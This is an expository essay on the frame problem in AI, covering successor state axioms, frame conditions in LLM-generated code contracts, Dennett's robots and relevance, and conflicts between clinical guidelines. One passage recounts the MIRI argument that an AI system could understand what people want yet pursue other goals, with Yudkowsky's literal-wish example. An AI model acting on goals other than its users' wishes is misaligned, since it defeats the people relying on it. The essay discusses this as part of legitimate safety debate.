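An author needs only one successor state axiom for each property and one axiom for each action, stating when someone can perform it. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is 1,100 axioms instead of almost 100,000, plus some routine axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions. The successor state axioms are also not very long. According to Brachman and Levesque, the length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

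### What the solutions take for granted

Reiter's method works only if the author has listed every way a property can change, which Brachman and Levesque call the completeness assumption. Taken literally, the colour axiom implies that only painting changes an object's colour. One can therefore prove that a red chair is still red after somebody leaves it in the sun for ten years. The author can add sunlight to the axiom, but has to know about fading first. Brachman and Levesque's version of the logic also cannot represent events that nobody has named, and it requires every action to have a definite result.

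The frame default handles surprises better. Neither method predicts that the chair will fade, but if someone reports that it has, a reasoner using the default withdraws the conclusion that it is still red, while the successor state axiom contradicts the report.

Indirect effects are a further difficulty. On the Space Shuttle, flipping a switch directly changed only its position, and all other effects followed from separate rules about how the system worked. Lifschitz explains that the engineers could combine these rules with the frame default, but that extending explanation closure to indirect effects is not straightforward.

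The completeness assumption is reasonable for some of the woman's properties but unworkable for others. The aspirin dose in her plan changes only when somebody edits the plan, because a plan is a document and people designed the ways of changing it. A short axiom can cover those changes. Her blood pressure depends on the naproxen, the diuretic, how much salt she eats, how well she slept and whether the doctor makes her nervous. A successor state axiom for blood pressure would be long, and nobody could be sure that it was complete. Reiter's method would shorten the list of things that don't change her blood pressure, but only if somebody already knew everything that affects it.

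The solutions also depend on the choice of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point in 1987 with an invented property: a particle is a "fridgeon" exactly when Fodor's fridge is running. Switching the fridge on therefore changes every particle in the universe. If such properties count, it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged, and the law of inertia loses its justification.

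The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fridgeons are easy to handle in logic, since one short axiom covers all the particles. Fodor's objection is about what justifies assuming inertia at all. The assumption is reasonable only for a well-chosen vocabulary, and it is hard to find a principle that admits "red" and excludes "fridgeon".

A doctor who asks for a list of everything that changes in the woman's treatment faces a mild, practical version of this problem. When the woman stops taking naproxen, each of her other eleven medicines gains the property of not being taken with naproxen. For most of them, this presumably matters about as little as being a fridgeon. It does matter for the aspirin and the diuretic, because naproxen interacts with both. A useful vocabulary would include the property for those two medicines and leave it out for the rest, and choosing that vocabulary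 takes medical knowledge that no solution to the frame problem contains.

### What will not change and what ought not to

A statement that something stays the same can be a domain assumption, which may be false, or a requirement, which someone may violate. The two are easy to confuse because their logic can look the same. "Moving the chair does not change its colour" is an assumption, while "The movers must not change the chair's colour" is a requirement. Frame axioms are assumptions, since McCarthy and Hayes wanted to predict what happens after an action. A "modifies" clause is a requirement, since it is meant to forbid certain changes.

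Confusing them in either direction can harm the woman. Suppose the doctor adds to the prompt that her kidney function must not change. The system controls only the text of the plan, and her kidneys may get worse whatever it contains. To be useful, the requirement has to become conditions on the plan, such as avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys and scheduling a blood test, together with the assumption that these measures are enough.

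Suppose instead that the doctor asks the system to replace the naproxen and leave every other dose alone. The system could follow this instruction exactly and still harm the patient. Naproxen may have been weakening her diuretic, so a diuretic dose that was right while she took naproxen may be too strong without it. Her blood pressure could then fall, and she might faint and break a hip. A better frame condition would require her blood pressure to stay the same and let the system adjust the diuretic.

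A prediction can help the doctor notice unintended changes, but it can't determine which changes are acceptable. Some change in blood pressure may be acceptable if it comes with less pain. Some researchers penalise AI systems for changes nobody asked for, but they also have to choose which changes count.

### Frame conditions in AI-written contracts

Programmers increasingly use language models to write formal contracts for code, so researchers can check whether the models include frame conditions, which state what must stay the same. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence and argues that existing methods largely neglect these conditions.

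The main example is a short C function that adds the first two numbers in a list and stores the sum at a memory location chosen by the caller. A language model wrote a contract for this function that required the list to exist and have a positive length, and the function to return 0 or −1. The contract did not specify what the function may change. The verification tool Frama-C still reported a full proof, because the function meets every condition in the contract.

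Preguss, the best earlier tool according to Zhou and colleagues, did better because its contract included a frame condition that allowed the function to change only the location for the sum. Frama-C proved this contract as well. However, a caller can choose the second place in the list as that location. The function then copies the first number there and adds the second number, which it has just overwritten, so a list containing 3 and 5 gives 6 instead of 8. The contract permits this call because it does not require the location for the sum to lie outside the list.

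The function obeyed the frame condition, because it changed only the location it was allowed to change. The condition failed to protect the list because two names referred to the same memory. Similarly, an instruction to stop the naproxen and leave everything else alone goes wrong if the woman also has a supermarket painkiller that is naproxen under a brand name.

AutoFraming handles such cases by analysing the code before a language model writes anything. It finds which parts of memory the function reads and writes, which of those parts could overlap harmfully, and which inputs affect each stored value. The tool turns these findings into frame conditions and has the model add the rest of the contract to them. It rejects any draft that deletes or weakens the frame conditions.

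The tool produced error-free frame conditions for 92.9% of 84 functions from real software. Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of 179% over the best earlier method, which implies that the earlier method succeeded for about a third of the functions. On 51 academic examples, the success rate rose from 80.4% to 96.1%. Earlier tools therefore got frame conditions wrong much more often on real code than on academic examples. The developers ran these tests on their own tool, and the tests cover only functions whose behaviour ACSL can describe completely.

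Other studies find incomplete contracts without isolating frame conditions. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, gave five language models 420 tasks from 121 Python and Java projects. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original code satisfied it in every test, and as complete if it also detected every deliberately broken version of the code. GPT-5 wrote complete sets in at most 17% of the Python tasks and 43% of the Java tasks. Newer models may do better. The broken versions mostly came from small edits, such as a different condition or a missing call, so many of them would fail to do something required rather than do something extra. A contract could detect all of those failures without including a frame condition.

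*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports a related bias towards simple postconditions that constrain only the output. For a function that finds a number's largest prime factor, one generated postcondition required the result to divide the number, but no condition excluded an input of 1, which has no prime factors. The missing condition concerns what must be true before the function runs, so this example is only indirect evidence about frame conditions.

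AutoFraming can infer missing frame conditions from the code, so the conditions describe what the code changes, which may differ from what it should change. If a bug makes the enrolment procedure overwrite a student's grades, the analysis will include the grades in what the procedure may change, and Frama-C may then prove the contract. To notice the mistake, somebody has to know that enrolling in a course should not affect grades.

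## Deciding what is relevant

Suppose arthritis has weakened the woman's hands so much that she can't open her pill bottles, and that neither the doctor's prompt nor any of the five guidelines mentions this. A treatment plan could then be medically sound and still leave her without medicine. Anyone who hears about the bottles knows at once that they matter. Thinking of them unprompted is harder, because she also has an eye colour, a favourite chair and a flat on the third floor, and nobody can consider everything about her. (The flat could matter too, if the lift breaks and she has to collect her own prescriptions.)

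The relevance problem is the difficulty of telling which facts bear on a task without examining them all. Philosophers also call this the frame problem, but Hayes and McDermott protested that it is unconnected to the narrower technical problem of the same name. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, also considers the connection superficial, but thinks that anyone who wants to explain human thought as computation still has to answer the philosophers.

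### Dennett's three robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces the problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is also on the wagon and explodes. R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

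The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before performing it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

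More knowledge would not have helped R1D1. Dennett imagines a version of the robot that knows the correct probability of every effect of its actions. It knows that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997, and that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996. It still has to find the one figure that matters before the bomb explodes. Adding rules about relevance doesn't help a purely deductive system either. Dennett cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that a new axiom can only add conclusions. The system would still derive the useless ones, and would also derive that they are irrelevant.

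### The argument that rules cannot settle relevance

The story illustrates an argument that combines points from Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards:

1. Any fact could turn out to bear on a task.
2. Which facts do bear on it depends on the context.
3. Recognising the context already takes a judgment about which of its features are relevant.
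4. No system has time to examine every fact before it acts.

If all four claims are true, a system cannot find the relevant facts by following rules. It would need rules for each context, then rules for recognising the context, then further rules for applying those, and so on without end. Examining every fact would avoid this regress but take too long.

Premise 1 comes from Fodor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared everyday reasoning with science, where nobody can say in advance what evidence will bear on a theory. In medicine, for example, researchers discovered that grapefruit juice strengthens certain blood-pressure drugs only because they had used it to hide the taste of alcohol in an experiment. Fast retrieval does not remove the difficulty. The encyclopedia points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in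 a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has realised that both matter.

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) illustrates premise 2 by changing Dennett's story. If the battery is on the floor, R1 can carry it out, and it doesn't matter that the bomb is on the wagon. If the temperature outside the room is −100 °C and the cold would freeze the bomb, R1 can safely pull out the wagon, so the temperature, which R1 had no reason to consider in the original story, becomes relevant.

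Premise 3 is Dreyfus's, and Gryz explains it with a drawing in which two dots are eyes. A viewer can recognise the dots as eyes only by seeing that the drawing is of a face. But to recognise the face, the viewer also has to pick out some features of the drawing. Dreyfus concluded that AI researchers who try to write rules for relevance face "a regress of contexts".

People do find relevant facts, usually within seconds, so the argument cannot apply to every thinker. Dennett compares this to a magic trick that seems impossible from the audience. Either one of the premises is false of people, or people do not find relevant facts by following rules.

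### Replies to the argument

Steven Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work* disputes the comparison between ordinary thinking and science behind premise 1. Fodor's standard is what the scientific community has achieved over thousands of years, and one person's common sense achieves far less. If so, ordinary thinking may not need access to every fact. This reply is good for making tea but weaker for expert work, because a doctor has to know about the grapefruit juice, although she can read about it rather than discover it herself.

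Minsky and Roger Schank tried to stop the regress in premise 3 by giving a system stereotypes, a stock of typical situations that each come with a list of what to expect. A system that recognises "visit to an arthritic patient" would automatically check her grip. Dennett thought such systems do well as long as the world matches their stereotypes. When it doesn't, they behave like insects repeating a fixed routine, and a designer has to add a provision for each new case. He also complained that nobody had a workable idea of how experience could guide people in forming stereotypes.

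McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy targets premise 4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a program updates the facts that its action is known to change and leaves the others alone. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates the cup's position and the cupboard's contents. It does not search its memory for other effects, so it acts quickly. But if a spoon was in the cup, the robot now has the wrong location for the spoon. R1 made the same mistake with the bomb. The strategy reduces the work of updating, but somebody still has to know which facts to update.

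Defenders of bounded rationality reject the standard the argument seems to set. They argue that a reasoner with limited time should consider a limited number of facts and will sometimes miss one that matters. People do too, for example when they are learning chess. Dennett suspects that people stay out of trouble partly by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go, rather than by planning well.

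Fodor answered that a reasoner who considers only some facts needs a boundary between those and the rest. Human limits may excuse having a boundary, but they do not determine where it should go, which was the original question. His answer is convincing if one wants a principle for drawing the boundary, but an engineer may not need one. The engineer can find a boundary by trial and error, even if nobody can justify it in general, and judge it by how often it leaves out something important. However, nobody can then guarantee that it leaves out nothing important.

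Dreyfus replied more radically that the whole argument showed researchers were wrong to model the mind as applying rules to stored statements. In his view, people rely mostly on skills and on having a body in a particular situation, and never face the problem. Gryz sums up this view by saying that AI needs its own Copernican revolution, after which the problem would disappear. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) discusses Dreyfus's claim that the frame problem arises partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

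An AI system does not gain a sense of relevance just because it stops storing knowledge as sentences. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks began building robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without a detailed internal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even Dreyfus thought these robots avoided the problem rather than solved it, because they responded only to fixed features of their environment. It adds that some philosophers think the problem also arises for neural networks, which store what they have learned as numerical connection strengths.

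### What language models change

A language model is a neural network of this kind. Instead of writing rules for relevance, its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Its predictions improve when it uses the right parts of the preceding text and gives little weight to the rest. When it produces a word, it does not go through stored facts one at a time as R1D1 did. It also does not have to identify the context in a separate step before choosing what to use, so Dreyfus's regress does not obviously arise.

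Training is also one workable answer to Dennett's complaint that nobody knew how experience could shape stereotypes. His other doubt still applies, because regularities learned from text are most useful in situations that resemble the text and may fail in unusual ones. A current model would very likely notice the bomb on R1's wagon, but that would prove little, since the story has been in print for decades.

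Yang and colleagues provide better evidence by testing requirements that a prompt leaves out. Besides the three tasks described earlier, they tested health advice and lesson planning. For health advice, they took 200 medical questions from HealthBench and drew up 20 requirements. Across the two additional tasks, the models met requirements 83.6% of the time when the prompt stated them and 59.5% of the time when it did not. They reliably met an unstated requirement in only 25.1% of cases, compared with 41.1% in the original three tasks.

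Whether the models supplied a requirement also depended on its source. In the original tasks, they reliably supplied 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts, 40.0% of those from brainstorming, and 21.5% of those from studying faulty outputs. This suggests that models most easily supply the requirements that people would have thought of anyway. But part of the difference comes from the method, because some model had already failed to meet each requirement found by studying faulty outputs.

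Developers and models also both tend to miss conditional requirements. These made up only 14.3% of the requirements from existing prompts, compared with 40% of the full set, and models seldom supplied them. "Check that the patient can open the container" is conditional because most patients can.

A model that meets an unstated requirement under one prompt may fail to meet it under another. For 65% of the requirements, at least one model met the requirement reliably under a prompt that did not state it, so the models were often capable but inconsistent. Yang and colleagues measured this inconsistency by changing which other requirements the prompt stated. Even after they excluded requirements that conflicted with each other, the rate at which outputs met a requirement typically varied by 7 or 8 percentage points between prompts when it was unstated, compared with 0.8 points when it was stated.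 Safety advice for people travelling alone was one of the unstable requirements. A doctor who adds a line about the format of the treatment plan could therefore lose a warning that the model had been giving without being asked.

These tests remove requirements but do not add distracting facts, so they measure whether a model can avoid R1's mistake but not whether it can avoid R1D1's. They also cover only requirements that developers had already put in a prompt or that a model suggested to the researchers. For example, the health list includes tips for storing and managing medicines, but nothing about opening the container. Newer models may score higher on such lists, but those scores would not measure how they handle a requirement that nobody listed.

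Models also have to recognise when an instruction has more than one reading. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) mentions a benchmark, AmbiEnt, on which even the best models of the time struggled to understand ambiguous statements. It also cites a system that improved a model's answers by first rewriting the user's instructions to include missing details. Such rewriting can help only if the system knows or correctly guesses those details.

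### Barnett's argument and the reply

Some writers on AI safety see the models' grasp of unstated wishes as evidence about whether human values are too complex to write down for a machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, had long argued that they are. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who wants to save his mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. The device that grants the wish may throw her out of the building, because he did not ask for her to be alive and unhurt.

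Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made this problem easier. His argument has three steps:

- MIRI described value specification, meaning the construction of a function that judges outcomes roughly as people do, as a hard problem in its own right. In 2017 it called writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible".
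- GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an ordinary person, and it gives its judgments in plain text. People could therefore ask such a model to evaluate outcomes and use its answers as the function.
- MIRI's researchers should conclude that this part of the problem is easier than they had thought.

The usual reply is that an AI system could understand its users' wishes perfectly and still have other goals. In the same 2017 document, MIRI compared this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not give up contraception. Nate Soares of MIRI recalls that researchers had always expected an advanced system to work out human values by reading and observing, and had thought the hard part was making it care about them.

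Barnett accepts the distinction and says he is not accusing MIRI of having expected AI systems to misunderstand people. He argues that MIRI considered both tasks hard, and that progress on one of them should count. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says it is logically possible that GPT-4 understands morality without caring about it, but he finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training has generalised well. He concedes that the same may not hold for systems smarter than people.

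Barnett's claim is about specification and the reply is about whether a system will act on what it knows, so both can be true. A model could describe very well what people want, and the same model or another system could still ignore that description.

Barnett's evidence is less helpful for the relevance problem because it concerns judgments of outcomes that somebody has already described. If the doctor asks whether it is bad to give a patient medicine in bottles she cannot open, any recent model will presumably agree that it is. But the doctor will ask this only if she has thought of the bottles. She could instead ask the model what might go wrong with the plan, but then she depends on its ability to identify problems nobody has mentioned, and models did this inconsistently in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

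### Noticing the pill bottles

If the woman's notes record that she struggles with jars and buttons, an AI system has to connect this with bottle caps to identify her problem. Many people have written about arthritis and childproof caps, so a language model may well do this, but a program limited to the five guidelines could not.

If the notes list only "osteoarthritis", the affected joints are unknown. The system can still recommend checking that she can open her medicines, or asking the pharmacist for easy-open caps. This advice takes little effort to follow. But a plan with a similar precaution for everything that might be wrong with a 79-year-old would be as unusable as R1D1's proofs, and she already has a long list of things to do.

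If she hurt her wrist last week but her notes mention only her lungs and blood pressure, the system lacks the information to work out that she cannot open the bottles, however well it reasons about relevance. A better model could mention bottles as a general possibility, but only the woman or someone who sees her at home can say whether she can open them.

### Certifying that nothing was missed

A system needs only one good idea to notice the bottles, but certifying that the plan overlooks nothing relevant means making a claim about every fact, including those nobody has considered. A system that notices the bottles might still miss her broken lift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the remaining philosophical question in similar terms, as how a robot could ever determine that it had revised every belief its action affected. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop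 thinking".

Language models often pick out the right facts without rules for doing so, which weakens the argument from relevance as a claim that machines can't notice what is relevant. It does much less to weaken the claim that they can't certify that nothing relevant was missed. In chess or a simple world of blocks, the designers fix the possible facts in advance, so a program can in principle check them all, but nobody has a complete list of the facts that could matter for a patient.

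Testing can provide a weaker kind of assurance. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must inspect to discover a missing requirement. Let r be the share of cases to which the requirement applies, v the share of those in which the output violates it, and n the chance that the developer notices a violation. Each output then reveals the problem with probability r × v × n, and the chance that N independent outputs all fail to reveal it is (1 − rvn)^N. To discover the problem with probability p, the developer therefore needs

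N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − rvn)

outputs. If a requirement applies to 20% of cases, outputs violate it half the time and the developer always notices, she needs 29 outputs for a 95% chance of discovering it.

A doctor may have to read many more plans to discover a problem like the pill bottles. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients cannot open their bottles, that 80% of their plans ignore this, and that a doctor reading such a plan notices the omission 10% of the time. She would have to read 748 plans for a 95% chance of discovering the problem. If she never thinks about bottles, she will not discover it however many plans she reads.

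The same reasoning puts a limit on how common problems of all kinds are, taken together. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen plans and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that, for patients like those in the sample, fewer than one plan in a thousand has a fault they would notice. They can find some of the faults they would miss in the plans by looking at what happens to patients. For example, a nurse who finds the woman's bottles still full at the end of the month knows that something is wrong, even if nobody had thought about the caps.

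## How experts' requirements conflict

A doctor who knew every relevant fact about the woman might still find no plan that satisfies all her specialists, even if each is competent and has good reasons. Such conflicts arise in several ways, and a remedy for one kind is often useless for another.

### Five kinds of conflict

The simplest kind of conflict is a contradiction, as when one guideline recommends aspirin and another recommends against it. Nobody can follow both, whatever the patient or circumstances, so someone has to change one of them.

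A divergence occurs when requirements are generally compatible but conflict in a particular circumstance, called the boundary condition. For example, the woman's two exercise guidelines conflict only if she has advanced nerve damage in her feet.

Requirements can also compete for a limited resource, such as money or time. Suppose five specialists each prescribe half an hour of daily exercises or measurements to a woman who can manage two hours a day. She can fit in any four of these programmes, but not all five. Comparing the programmes two at a time would miss this conflict, because every pair fits.

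Experts may agree on the facts and still accept different amounts of risk. Two doctors may both believe that a drug gives a patient a 2% chance of serious bleeding. If one accepts a risk of up to 3% and the other only up to 1%, they will disagree about whether to prescribe it. Better evidence would end the dispute only if it moved the estimate out of the range between 1% and 3%. Reference works also differ on when a drug should be ruled out. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) reports that the manufacturer's information for the antidepressant amitriptyline ruled it out for anyone with a history of heart attack, while the British National Formulary, the main reference for prescribers in the UK, ruled it out only in the immediate recovery period. This difference may come from different tolerances for risk or from different readings of the evidence.

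Finally, experts may use the same word in different senses. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a "warehouse", which one person on a project takes to be a main storage site and another a decentralised distribution hub. A physiotherapist and a social worker might both require that the woman "stay independent", but the physiotherapist means that she walks unaided and the social worker means that she lives at home. They would agree on the wording but expect different plans. People also sometimes argue over wording even though they want the same thing.

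These conflicts can look identical when written down. If the rheumatologist writes "naproxen" and the cardiologist writes "no naproxen", they may disagree about how much bleeding risk is acceptable, or the cardiologist may object only while the woman takes aspirin, which would make the conflict a divergence. The doctor has to ask for their reasons to find out.

### Divergence, condition by condition

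The term comes from *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998), which describes divergence as a weaker form of conflict. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, restate the definition. Let G₁ to Gₙ be the requirements, which this literature calls goals, and let Dom be the relevant facts about the world. The goals diverge if there is a boundary condition BC that meets three conditions:

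1. {Dom, BC, G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ} ⊨ false. When BC holds, nothing can satisfy all the goals.
2. {Dom, BC, all the goals except Gᵢ} ⊭ false, for every i. Dropping any one goal removes the contradiction.
3. BC ≠ ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ). The boundary condition is not simply the statement that the goals are not all met.

The second condition ensures that every goal on the list contributes to the conflict. It also excludes impossible circumstances, because these would produce a contradiction even with a goal removed.

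Without the third condition, almost any two requirements would diverge. Take "the door is green" and "the soup is hot". The formula "the door is not green or the soup is not hot" contradicts the pair but is compatible with either one alone, so it meets the first two conditions, yet nobody would say that the requirements conflict. The third condition rules out this formula but not close variants, such as "it is Tuesday, and the door is not green or the soup is not hot". A person therefore has to judge whether a proposed boundary condition describes a circumstance that makes the goals conflict or merely a failure to meet them.

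The standard example in this field is a mine pump that must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the air. The pump can meet both rules for years, until high water and methane occur together.

### The ward door

The exit of a dementia ward has the same structure. The fire officer requires the door to be unlocked whenever there is a fire. The nurses require it to be locked whenever a resident who might wander off is standing at it. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "at some time", the requirements and their boundary condition are:

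- Fire: □(fire → unlocked)
- Wandering: □(resident at door → ¬unlocked)
- Boundary condition: ◇(fire ∧ resident at door)

The first condition holds because, if a fire breaks out while a resident is at the door, the door would have to be both locked and unlocked. The second holds because the staff could keep the door locked if the fire officer's requirement were dropped, and could open it if the nurses' requirement were dropped. The third holds because a fire with a resident at the door is an event in the world that can be described without mentioning whether anyone has met the requirements.

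A lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds removes the conflict. The door stays locked while the alarm is silent, and the nurses' requirement becomes:

□(resident at door ∧ ¬alarm → ¬unlocked)

If the alarm sounds whenever there is a fire, the lock satisfies the fire officer. The revised requirement does not apply while the alarm is sounding, so the requirements no longer contradict each other when there is a fire and a resident is at the door.

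The lock works because the nurses accept a weaker requirement, since no lock could satisfy both original ones. They would probably agree at once, because they lock the door to keep residents safe and a locked door is dangerous in a fire. In return, they might ask that a staff member go to the exit whenever the alarm sounds. These two changes match the two ways of resolving conflicts that van Lamsweerde and colleagues discuss, transforming existing requirements and introducing new ones.

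The solution also depends on a new domain assumption, that the alarm sounds whenever there is a fire and only then. The door stays locked if the alarm misses a fire, and a resident can walk out after setting off the alarm by hand. The hospital could instead build an enclosed garden outside the exit and leave the door unlocked. The nurses would then have to accept that their goal was to keep residents from getting lost, and that the locked door was only a means to it.

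### When "nothing else changes" causes the conflict

The fire officer and the nurses want different things from the same door. Experts can also contradict each other when they want changes to entirely different things, if each adds that everything else must stay the same. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter show this with a student who switches courses. One procedure drops a student from a course and another enrols a student in a course. Suppose that a student wants to leave history for physics:

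- Drop: the student is no longer on the history list, and nothing else changes.
- Enrol: the student is on the physics list, and nothing else changes.

A program can satisfy either specification alone, but none can satisfy both at once, so an engineer can't specify the switch by requiring both results. The drop procedure's last clause forbids any change to the physics list, and the enrol procedure's last clause forbids any change to the history list.

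Running the procedures one after the other avoids the contradiction, because each clause then covers only its own step. But if someone else takes the last place in physics between the two steps, the student ends up in neither course. It is safer to collect the intended changes and add "nothing else changes" once, at the end. Borgida and colleagues do this with Reiter's method, under which a student's place on a course list changes only if someone enrols or drops that student.

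Two specialists' instructions for the same patient can contradict each other if taken literally. A cardiologist might write "increase the diuretic, no other changes", while a rheumatologist writes "stop the naproxen, no other changes". Any doctor would read "no other changes" as "no other changes from me" and carry out both instructions. An AI system that merged the instructions sensibly would do the same.

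The merged plan is consistent, but it could still make the woman faint, because stopping the naproxen and increasing the diuretic could both lower her blood pressure. Each specialist's advice may be right if her other medicines stay the same, but following both letters changes two medicines at once. Deleting "no other changes" removes the contradiction from the text, but both recommendations still depend on that assumption. It would be better to stop the naproxen first, measure her blood pressure after a while, and only then decide about the diuretic.

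### Twelve guidelines read together

Guideline panels are in much the same position as the two specialists. According to *Assessing the extent of drug interactions among patients with multimorbidity*, a 2017 study protocol, only four of the 250 clinical guidelines published by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) took account of more than one condition.

Dumbreck and colleagues measured the effects of this omission. Boyd and colleagues had applied guidelines to a single invented patient, but Dumbreck and colleagues thought such studies probably overstate the problem because the researchers choose the combination of diseases. They instead took 12 NICE guidelines for common long-term conditions and listed the drugs that each one recommends starting. A general practitioner and two pharmacists then used the BNF to check the drugs from three of the guidelines. They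 counted an interaction as potentially serious if the BNF advised avoiding the combination or using it only with caution and monitoring.

| Guideline | Drugs or drug classes recommended | Potentially serious drug-drug interactions | Interactions the guideline mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 23 | 133 | Two, both involving potassium-sparing diuretics |
| Depression | 13 | 89 | Only the bleeding risk when patients combine a common class of antidepressants with aspirin or similar painkillers |
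| Heart failure | 11 | 111 | None |

Conflicts between a drug and another disease were rarer, with 32 for the diabetes drugs, six for the depression drugs and ten for the heart failure drugs. All but five of these 48 involved chronic kidney disease, so a panel could deal with most of them by asking whether its patients are likely to have that disease.

The counts are of pairs of drugs, not harmed patients. No patient takes all 23 diabetes drugs, and "potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. But Dumbreck and colleagues left out drugs for short illnesses, such as antibiotics, and including more guidelines would have added pairs. The guidelines date from 2006 to 2011, and NICE has since replaced many of them.

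The figures also depend on what the researchers counted as a conflict. An American study found that a fifth of older adults were taking a drug for one condition that could make another worse. It included beta blockers, a type of heart drug, taken by patients who also have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Dumbreck and colleagues left these out because, according to the BNF, the benefit outweighs the risk for most of these patients. Anyone who builds a table of conflicts for an AI system must set a similar threshold before the system can detect conflicts.

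Dumbreck and colleagues concluded that there are too many interactions for a printed guideline to cover more than a minority of them. They suggested electronic guidelines that combine the recommendations for all of a patient's conditions.

### Merging two guidelines by computer

*Clinical Practice Guidelines and Comorbid Diseases* (Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that merges two guidelines for one patient. Its example combines a guideline for high blood pressure with one for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Doctors usually treat the clot with an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting, but anticoagulants could cause bleeding in the brain during a "hypertensive urgency", when blood pressure is extremely high. Doctors can then place a filter in a large vein to catch clots, but guidelines for thrombosis do not explicitly describe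 this interaction between the two conditions.

One of the two patients in the paper has a hypertensive urgency and a clot. He or she has no history of severe bleeding but has previously reacted badly to heparin, the most common anticoagulant in hospitals. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It receives both guidelines as flow charts and turns every path through a chart into a logical sentence. For this patient, the thrombosis chart leads to "give an alternative anticoagulant and arrange a follow-up visit". The sentence also rules out every other action in that chart, including heparin and the filter.
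2. It looks for direct contradictions between the two guidelines. They have only one action in common, the follow-up visit, and both recommend it. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make all the sentences true, finds a solution.
3. It adds rules about interactions that neither guideline contains. One of these forbids combining a hypertensive urgency with an alternative anticoagulant. The solver now finds no solution.
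4. It identifies the items in the violated rule, here the urgency and the anticoagulant, and looks for a stored revision that applies to them. The revision replaces "anticoagulant and no filter" with "filter and no anticoagulant".
5. It runs the solver again and finds a plan consisting of the filter, tablets for blood pressure and a follow-up visit.

If no stored revision had worked, the algorithm would have reported failure. The other patient needs no revision, because the thrombosis guideline already leads to the filter for patients with a history of severe bleeding.

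Step 1 applies a version of "nothing else changes" by treating any action that a path does not mention as forbidden. It does this only for actions in the same chart, so the thrombosis guideline does not forbid blood pressure tablets, and the algorithm avoids most of the trouble in the course-switching example. But the follow-up visit appears in both charts. If one guideline had left the visit out of a single path, perhaps because its writers thought it was obvious, the algorithm would have treated the omission as a prohibition and reported a contradiction.

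People have to draw the flow charts, enter the patient's data, and write both the interaction rules and the revisions by hand. The algorithm's result is only as safe as those rules. In the example, all three rules about anticoagulants mention a hypertensive urgency, but none mentions a hypertensive emergency, in which the high pressure has also damaged organs. For a patient with an emergency, the same clot and no history of severe bleeding, the algorithm would recommend an anticoagulant and report the plan as safe. Wilk and colleagues describe their rules as a selection, so a clinical version would presumably cover emergencies. Somebody would still have to notice the gap, because the solver cannot detect a missing rule.

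A reference work like the BNF could provide many of the rules about interactions, but it would help less with the revisions, because a warning against combining two drugs does not determine which one to stop. Experts might have to make that choice for 133 pairs in the diabetes guideline alone.

The 2013 algorithm handled only two guidelines at a time, so it would miss a conflict that arises only among three or more, such as the competition for the woman's two hours. It also could not adjust doses, so it could not reduce her diuretic. Wilk and colleagues were working on both limits. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Comorbidity* (2017) describes a similar system that handles any number of guidelines. Physicians approve each change to a guideline and write the plan themselves where conflicts remain. *ROAD2H*, a later system for lung patients who also have heart or kidney disease, stores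 the effect each treatment should have on some measurement. Its rules can use this information to detect conflicts, and it then suggests alternative plans.

### What it costs to find a conflict

Testing whether a set of requirements can all be met is a satisfiability problem. For statements that are simply true or false, the problem is NP-complete. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of statements, and most experts doubt that a fundamentally faster method exists. Requirements about what happens over time, like those for the ward door, are thought to be even harder to test.

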